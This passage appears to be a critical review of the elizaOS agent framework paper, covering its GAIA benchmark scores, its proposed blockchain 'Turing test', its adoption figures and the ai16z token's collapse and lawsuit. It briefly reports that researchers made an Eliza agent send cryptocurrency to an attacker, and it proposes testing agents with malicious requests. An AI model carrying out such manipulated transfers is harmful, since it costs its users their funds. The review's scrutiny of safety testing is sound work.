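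Mialon and colleagues report that the whole benchmark has 146 Level 1, 245 Level 2 and 75 Level 3 questions. They released the answers to 166 questions and kept 300 answers private for a leaderboard, but they don't split the private set by level. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) lists 165 public questions, with 53, 86 and 26 at the three levels. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 93, 159 and 49. The weights used above are therefore right to within one Level 3 question, which would change Eliza's average by less than a tenth of a point. The older scores fit 48 Level 3 questions better than 49, because 12 correct answers out of 48 is exactly 25%, and no whole number of correct answers out of 49 gives that score.

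#### Different questions

The systems in the table didn't all answer the same questions. The four weighted averages fit the private set's weights, but the baseline averages in Zhuge and colleagues' table fit the public set's. GPT-4 is in both tables and scored 6.06% on the public questions and 4% on the private ones, so the choice of set can shift a score. The Eliza paper doesn't identify which set Eliza answered. With the public set's weights, Eliza would average 22.3% and GPTSwarm 21.3%.

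Eliza's own scores are hard to match to either set. A score of 4.36% doesn't correspond to any whole number of right answers out of 26 or 48, or to an average over ten or fewer runs. The authors may have averaged more runs, used a different selection of questions or made an error. The paper gives neither the number of runs nor the number of right answers, so a reader can't tell which.

#### The lead over GPTSwarm

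After the correction, Eliza leads GPTSwarm by one percentage point, or about three questions in 300. Zhuge and colleagues ran GPTSwarm five times, and its scores varied with standard deviations of 3.25 points at Level 1, 1.27 at Level 2 and 2.43 at Level 3. Eliza's leads of 1.65, 0.77 and 0.51 points are smaller than the standard deviation at every level, so another run of either system could easily reverse the order.

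In Eliza's favour, it used three agents, while the GPTSwarm figures come from seven. With three agents, GPTSwarm averaged 28.30% at Level 1, almost four points below Eliza. This lead would mean more if both systems had used the same model and tools, but the Eliza paper doesn't name the model behind its agents.

The most serious gap is that the paper doesn't say which model produced the Eliza score. In the paper's table, GPT-4o scores 25 points higher than GPT-4. Tools and voting also have a large effect. Zhuge and colleagues' Level 1 scores ranged from about 16% to 31% depending on which tools their agents had and how the agents combined their answers. The Eliza score therefore reflects the model, tools, voting and framework together, and nobody can work out how much the framework contributed.

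The GAIA results also don't show that Eliza beat GPTSwarm's main invention, a way for groups of agents to improve their own prompts and connections automatically, because Zhuge and colleagues didn't use it in their GAIA test.

Eliza trailed GPT-4o by about seven points and Langfun, an agent system by Daiyi Peng, by 27. Walters and his co-authors fairly call the result "moderate performance". They also mention a comparison with GPT models that had plugins, but the 4% listed for GPT-4 looks like the model's score without them. Mialon and colleagues got 15% from GPT-4 when they chose suitable plugins for it by hand.

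#### GAIA in 2026

All of these scores are very low by current standards. On the official GAIA leaderboard, an entry from CustomGPT.ai dated 3 June 2026 scores 93.36%, slightly above the human figure. The company reports 281 correct answers out of 301 in *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026). In April, Steel.dev, which tracks such results, listed OPS-Agentic-Search first with 92.36%.

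CustomGPT.ai used publicly available models and credits its result to the software around them, which checked each step and tried other routes when a web page or tool failed. This supports the general idea that a good framework can help a model, but it is not evidence for Eliza's framework. A current Eliza agent with a 2026 model would probably score far above 22%, but a builder would have to rerun the test to find out how far. The private set would be better for this because the answers to the public questions have been available for years, and the maintainers have closed the public leaderboard as uninformative.

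Mialon and colleagues designed GAIA so that assistants browse websites without posting comments or making bookings. People use Eliza mainly to post on social media and move money, so even a perfect GAIA score would be little evidence that it does those tasks well.

### The blockchain "Turing test"

The paper contains no measurement of how well Eliza handles blockchain tasks. Its authors considered comparing frameworks by transplanting Eliza's features into them, but found this too time-consuming and complicated. They instead proposed a standard for future agents, which they called a Turing test. Alan Turing's test asked whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation. Theirs is a checklist of abilities in three stages:

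- A basic agent can create wallets, send and receive tokens, use smart contracts, trade through simple interfaces and work with social media. Its developers must also have attacked it themselves to find dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red teaming.
- An intermediate agent adds newer AI functions, such as making video from text, searching documents and transcribing audio, along with tested tools for privacy and safety.
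- An advanced agent can take an instruction, plan the steps and carry them out with a disorganised collection of software tools and no human help.

An agent passes only if it completes every task in all three stages. Walters and his co-authors placed Eliza between the basic and intermediate stages, and expected that within a few years agents would be able to carry out long, complex plans.

The paper gives no specific tasks, pass mark or success rates for its stages, so another team couldn't repeat the assessment. It also isn't clear what was holding Eliza back, since the paper lists plugins for several of the intermediate functions, including video and transcription. The stages also confuse an agent's skill with the tools it has, since an agent with a plugin that makes 3D models can still send a payment to the wrong address.

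The most serious gap is that the paper reports no red teaming. It describes such testing as paramount at the basic stage, which it says Eliza was already leaving. Within months, the Princeton and Sentient researchers made an Eliza agent send cryptocurrency to an attacker.

A builder could run a more useful and fairly simple test by giving several frameworks the same model and the same 100 requests on a test network, then counting the transactions that sent the right amount of the right token to the right recipient. Some of the requests should be ambiguous or malicious, because an agent that carries out every instruction could still be unsafe.

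Later evidence from real wallets doesn't fill this gap. Yu and colleagues examined agents built with Eliza between October 2024 and November 2025. The blockchain recorded what each wallet did, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the agent had started a transaction or a person had signed it by hand. They also noted that outsiders can't see which plugins a deployed agent uses. Two of the three researchers' employers, Pantera Capital and Ava Labs, are in the crypto business, so the researchers' caution is unlikely to reflect hostility to the field.

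Members of the Eliza team told these researchers that they, like Walters, had a low opinion of models as traders. If they were right, agents at the time were still far from the advanced stage, at least in trading.

### Performance and the admitted limitations

According to its abstract, the paper shows how Eliza achieves "stable performance". The rest of the paper describes the runtime's parts and includes code, but it gives no figures for crashes, response times, memory use or the number of agents one machine can run. It reports GAIA results, but not how much they varied between runs.

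Some of the printed code also does less than the paper says. The paper calls the settings check in its image plugin "robust", but the check passes if the developer has supplied an API key for any one of several providers. An agent set to use a provider whose key is missing would pass the check and fail later. The paper gives readers no way to tell whether Eliza ran reliably in January 2025, though it may have done so for many people.

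The section on limitations is more candid, and later versions of Eliza make it possible to see what became of each problem.

Developers had no explicit way to set up a workflow, a fixed series of steps such as gathering data from several sources and summarising it every morning. Walters and his co-authors recommended Dify and Coze, which have visual tools for this. Eliza's later documentation includes scheduled tasks, which should cover the timing. But elizaOS's March 2026 README doesn't list a workflow system among the main features, so a builder who needs one could check the plugins first or use another tool alongside Eliza.

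The runtime also needed to become more efficient. According to the January 2025 paper, the computing load of several agents could grow "exponentially" with their context and memory, but the paper includes no measurements of this. Version 1's option to request only parts of an agent's state should avoid some unnecessary work. The March 2026 README has no efficiency figures, so it can't be used to check whether the problem is smaller. Before renting a server to run many agents on one machine, it is worth measuring memory use and response times with two or three.

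The clearest progress was in support for programming languages. The January 2025 paper proposed adding other languages, particularly Python and Rust. By March 2026 the repository had both, and the Rust version could also run in web browsers through WebAssembly, a format for compiled code. The quick-start instructions in the README still used TypeScript throughout. The README didn't state whether every plugin worked with all three versions, so a Python developer would need to check that the necessary plugins are available before choosing Eliza.

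## Measuring how widely Eliza was adopted

Developers can download and run Eliza without telling anyone, so nobody has a complete count of the agents built with it. The public figures measure other things. A star on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, is a bookmark that takes one click. A fork is a copy of the code in a user's own account, which someone might make to build an agent, propose a change or look around. Downloads from npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, are a closer measure of use, but automated systems account for many of them. The contributor count covers people who have at least worked on the code. The best evidence would be agents that did a job for somebody over a long period, but there is little of it.

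### Stars and forks

Eliza had about 11,000 stars on the day its paper appeared. In the table, each daily rate is the average since the row above.

| Date | Stars | New stars a day | Forks | New forks a day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2025 | 11,087 | | 3,018 | | Ecosyste.ms |
| 7 April 2025 | 15,414 | 51 | 5,026 | 24 | Ecosyste.ms |
| 20 August 2025 | 16,621 | 9 | 5,302 | 2 | Ecosyste.ms |
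| 21 April 2026 | 18,222 | 7 | 5,493 | 0.8 | Ecosyste.ms |
| 30 May 2026 | 18,484 | 7 | 5,551 | 1.5 | elizaOS |

Eliza gained about 51 stars a day in the first period ((15,414 − 11,087) / 85 days). The rate had dropped to 9 by summer, then settled at around 7. Forks slowed even more sharply. This slowdown is hard to see in the totals because people rarely remove old stars, so a project can lose most of its audience and still have a high count.

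The latest figures are from early October 2026, when Beam's *elizaOS/eliza*, a profile on a site that tracks AI tools, showed about 19,000 stars and 5,800 forks. These numbers are rounded, so it is impossible to tell whether star growth had slowed further, but forks had grown by roughly two a day since May, a little faster than over the previous winter.

The number of open issues on GitHub (reported bugs and requests) fell from 293 in January 2025 to 4 on 1 May 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms. This drop is not clear evidence of good maintenance, because some issues may have been closed without being solved. An April 2026 update from elizaOS (2026) describes a clean-up in which the team closed stale issues at least eight months old.

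### Contributors and downloads

Contributor counts are hard to use because the available ones are inconsistent. Beam listed 682 contributors in May 2026 and 159 in October. A count of past contributors doesn't normally fall, so the site probably changed how it counts them. A smaller figure from the project itself is easier to interpret. elizaOS (2025) counted seven active contributors and one new pull request (a proposed code change) in the 24 hours to 20 November 2025. One day is a tiny sample, but it suggests a small group was doing the work at that point.

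Downloads of Eliza's core package grew while its growth in GitHub stars slowed. The package's npm page, *@elizaos/core*, showed 5,063 weekly downloads in about late April 2025. In about May 2026, the package-tracking site DepScope showed 44,763, almost nine times as many.

Part of the increase may come from automated downloads. npm's *numeric precision matters*, a post on the registry's old blog, explains that the count includes downloads by build servers, bots that analyse packages, and mirrors, which are servers that copy the whole registry. A company that rebuilds its software on a fresh machine after every change can download the same package hundreds of times. Amplifying's *npm downloads* gives an extreme example from May 2026, when daily installs of OpenAI's coding agent Codex jumped from about 1 million to between 13 and 46 million for a week before falling back.

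Frequent releases also raise the download count, because each mirror fetches every new version once. Eliza's core package had 730 versions in about 65 weeks, or 11 a week. Tenable's *Download pumping* describes attackers who publish many versions of a package to make it look popular, but nothing suggests that Eliza's developers did this. If 50 mirrors copied every version, they would account for roughly 550 downloads a week, just over 1% of the 2026 figure, so mirrors explain little of the growth. Automated builds could explain much more, but the npm figures don't separate them from installations by people.

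Around late July 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *npmjs.org "eliza" keyword* listed 31,700 monthly downloads for Eliza's command-line tool but only 30 for the Binance plugin, 21 for NEAR and 14 for BNB Smart Chain. A new version of each plugin had come out about a month earlier, so mirrors and robots could have made most of the plugins' downloads. The paper presented support for many blockchains as a strength, but hardly anyone seems to have installed some of these plugins from npm. Anyone who builds with one of them will probably find bugs that nobody has reported.

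Mastra, another TypeScript framework for agents, had 16,181 stars and 572,239 downloads in a month, according to Ecosyste.ms' *@mastra/core* page, stored in September 2025. Eliza had slightly more stars that summer, but Mastra's core package had 18 times as many downloads as Eliza's command-line tool. These counts cover different kinds of package and may be several weeks apart, so the true ratio could be well above or below 18. Eliza's core package had about 194,000 downloads a month in 2026, still only a third of Mastra's 2025 figure. Eliza attracted as much attention as Mastra but probably had much less routine use.

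### The $20 billion claim

In a section of the elizaOS paper headed "Massive Adoption", Walters and his co-authors measured adoption by collecting partnership announcements since July 2024 and adding up the market value of selected partners. They reported a total above $20 billion on 1 January 2025 and presented it as a sign of growing confidence in Eliza.

The market value of a crypto project is the price of its token multiplied by the number of tokens in circulation. If a blockchain company with tokens worth $5 billion builds one Eliza agent to answer questions on Discord, it adds $5 billion to the total, even if the agent gets ten questions a day. A developer who runs a thousand busy agents but has no token adds nothing. Measured adoption also doubles when token prices double, even if there are no new installations.

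The total may be correct as a sum of token values, but readers can't check it because the text of the paper gives no value for any individual partner. It also doesn't show how much of the total came from one or two large projects. The paper also reports comparing Eliza's adoption with that of Myshell, Virtuals and Swarm, but gives no figures for those three.

Partnership announcements are weak evidence of adoption, even setting aside the prices. Two companies can announce a partnership before either has written any code, and neither has much reason to announce that the work has stopped. The paper could have reported how many partners had an agent running on a given day and how many messages or transactions those agents handled, which the partners would have known.

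### Who used it

The best-known Eliza agent was Marc AIndreessen, named after the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. It was central to ai16z, which its founders presented as a fund run mainly by an autonomous agent, according to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026).

How much the fund's agent decided is in dispute. ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm*, an article on a later lawsuit, says the crypto news site Protos reported on 30 October 2024, within a week of the launch, that people were operating the agent. An agent can write its own posts while a person approves each trade, and Yu and colleagues met the same uncertainty in wallet records. The fund is good evidence that people used Eliza to run a public character, but poor evidence that an Eliza agent could manage investments alone.

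Fleek, a hosting company, built a product on Eliza. According to the April 2025 README reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the service let people deploy an agent in one click, starting from a template or from a character file they wrote or uploaded. Fleek also published a plugin that connects Eliza agents to outside tools. It had 4,200 downloads a month in mid-2025, far more than most of the blockchain plugins. Fleek's investment in the software is stronger evidence of adoption than a partnership announcement, but it doesn't show how many customers kept their agents running or how much freedom the agents had.

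The Eliza team also built agents for its own use. A February 2026 copy of its GitHub page lists Otaku, which elizaOS describes as an "autonomous DeFi trading and research agent" (DeFi means financial services that run on blockchains). Otaku had 26 GitHub stars, compared with about 17,500 for the framework. The listing includes no trading record to support the description of Otaku as autonomous.

A few people built Eliza plugins for uses outside finance. The mid-2025 npm listing includes one from a longevity research project, with 992 downloads in a month, and another that read the output of quantum chemistry software. The quantum chemistry plugin's author later removed it.

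### How much the token drove attention

The ai16z token gave people a reason to follow Eliza even if they had no plans to build an agent. Andreessen mentioned the project on X within days of its launch, and the lawsuit alleges that his post alone pushed the token's total value to $80 million. The price peaked at about $2.47 on 2 January 2025. The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'* puts the token's peak total value at $2.5 billion, while the complaint puts it above $2.6 billion. By March the price had fallen 92%.

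The paper therefore came out ten days after the peak, when interest in the project was close to its highest. GitHub stars followed a similar course to the price, growing rapidly in early 2025 and slowing sharply after April. Speculation probably brought in many of the early stars, since people who buy a token have a reason to look at and promote the project behind it.

The timing doesn't prove this, however. The figure of 51 stars a day is an average over a period in which the token lost most of its value, and daily counts would be needed to see whether new stars fell along with the price. Competing frameworks also appeared in 2025, and new projects often slow down once the most interested developers have found them. People were still forking the code in 2026, when the token was worth almost nothing, so some interest clearly remained after the price fell.

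By August 2026, Cointelegraph put the token's value at $2.1 million and The Defiant at about $305,000. The team had replaced ai16z with a new token, elizaOS, in late 2025, so the two outlets may have counted different tokens. Either figure is more than 99.9% below the peak. Holders had complained in April that progress on the software did not raise the token's price. Their complaint was reasonable, since anyone can use Eliza under its licence without buying a token.

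### The tokenholders' lawsuit

On 20 April 2026, a token buyer named Gorka Pikabea filed a proposed class action in federal court in New York through Burwick Law. The defendants included Walters, Eliza Labs and the ai16z DAO. The complaint alleged deceptive practices, false advertising, negligent misrepresentation and unjust enrichment. It identified at least 3,945 wallets that had lost money, according to ClaimDepot.

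Pikabea mainly alleged that the defendants had sold ai16z as a fund run by an autonomous agent, although Walters and other insiders controlled it. Pikabea also alleged that Walters said in November 2024 that there would be no new coin, while he was already working on one. When the new token came out on 19 November, an older one called eliza fell about 87%. The complaint linked one of the fund's managing partners to a wallet that sold just before Walters's announcement, and presented the sale as insider trading.

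Another allegation concerned the switch to the new token, which raised the supply from 1.1 billion to 11 billion. Holders needed ten new tokens for each old one to keep their share of the supply. Pikabea alleged that they received only 60% of the new tokens, while the rest went to private investors, the team and entities the defendants controlled. On those figures, someone who owned 1% of the old tokens would have ended up with 0.6% of the new ones.

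According to elizaOS (2026), core developer Odilitime called the suit meritless and said the team had code to prove it had built everything it promised. The elizaOS repository held 17,543 commits, or recorded changes, by about March 2026, which shows the software was real. But it doesn't show who made the fund's investment decisions or whether the team divided the new tokens fairly.

No court decided those questions, because the two sides settled. Walters announced the settlement on X on 4 August and said the project had handed its remaining treasury and other available funds to a group of holders represented by Burwick Law. "Their claim was ridiculous, but we didn't have the capital to legally fight it," he wrote, as quoted by The Block. The published reports do not give the settlement amount.

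By 12 April, eight days before Pikabea filed the lawsuit, Walters had announced that Eliza Labs was shutting down. He blamed market conditions, a treasury that was running out and missed revenue targets, according to elizaOS. The separate foundation responsible for the token still had funds on 24 April, according to elizaOS's *Fact Briefing* (2026). In August, Walters said that the foundation was also winding down and would no longer support the token, including through buybacks.

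### Development without a token

Walters said he would start again with the open-source software, adding, "I am never letting a token come close to Eliza again." He also said he owned the project's intellectual property. That lets him keep tokens out of his own project, but it doesn't stop other people from using the MIT-licensed code in agents that promote their own tokens.

The decision removes both a source of money and a conflict between people who want reliable software and people who want news that raises the token's price. When Eliza Labs closed, the project moved from paid development to community work led by Walters and Odilitime, according to a Discord summary from elizaOS (2026). Castro (2026) reports in *ElizaOS Founder Declares Token "Dead" Due to Lawsuit Settlement* that, hours before declaring the token dead, Walters told followers that the team was raising capital for the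 software.

Development continued after the announcement. The early October profile on Beam dates the latest commit to 13 days earlier, about 22 September, seven weeks after Walters's post. That is a long gap for a project that had averaged nearly 30 commits a day up to March 2026, though the tracker may have missed work on other branches. Before starting a new agent, a builder should check the repository for recent commits and whether anyone is still answering bug reports, especially for the plugins that handle money.
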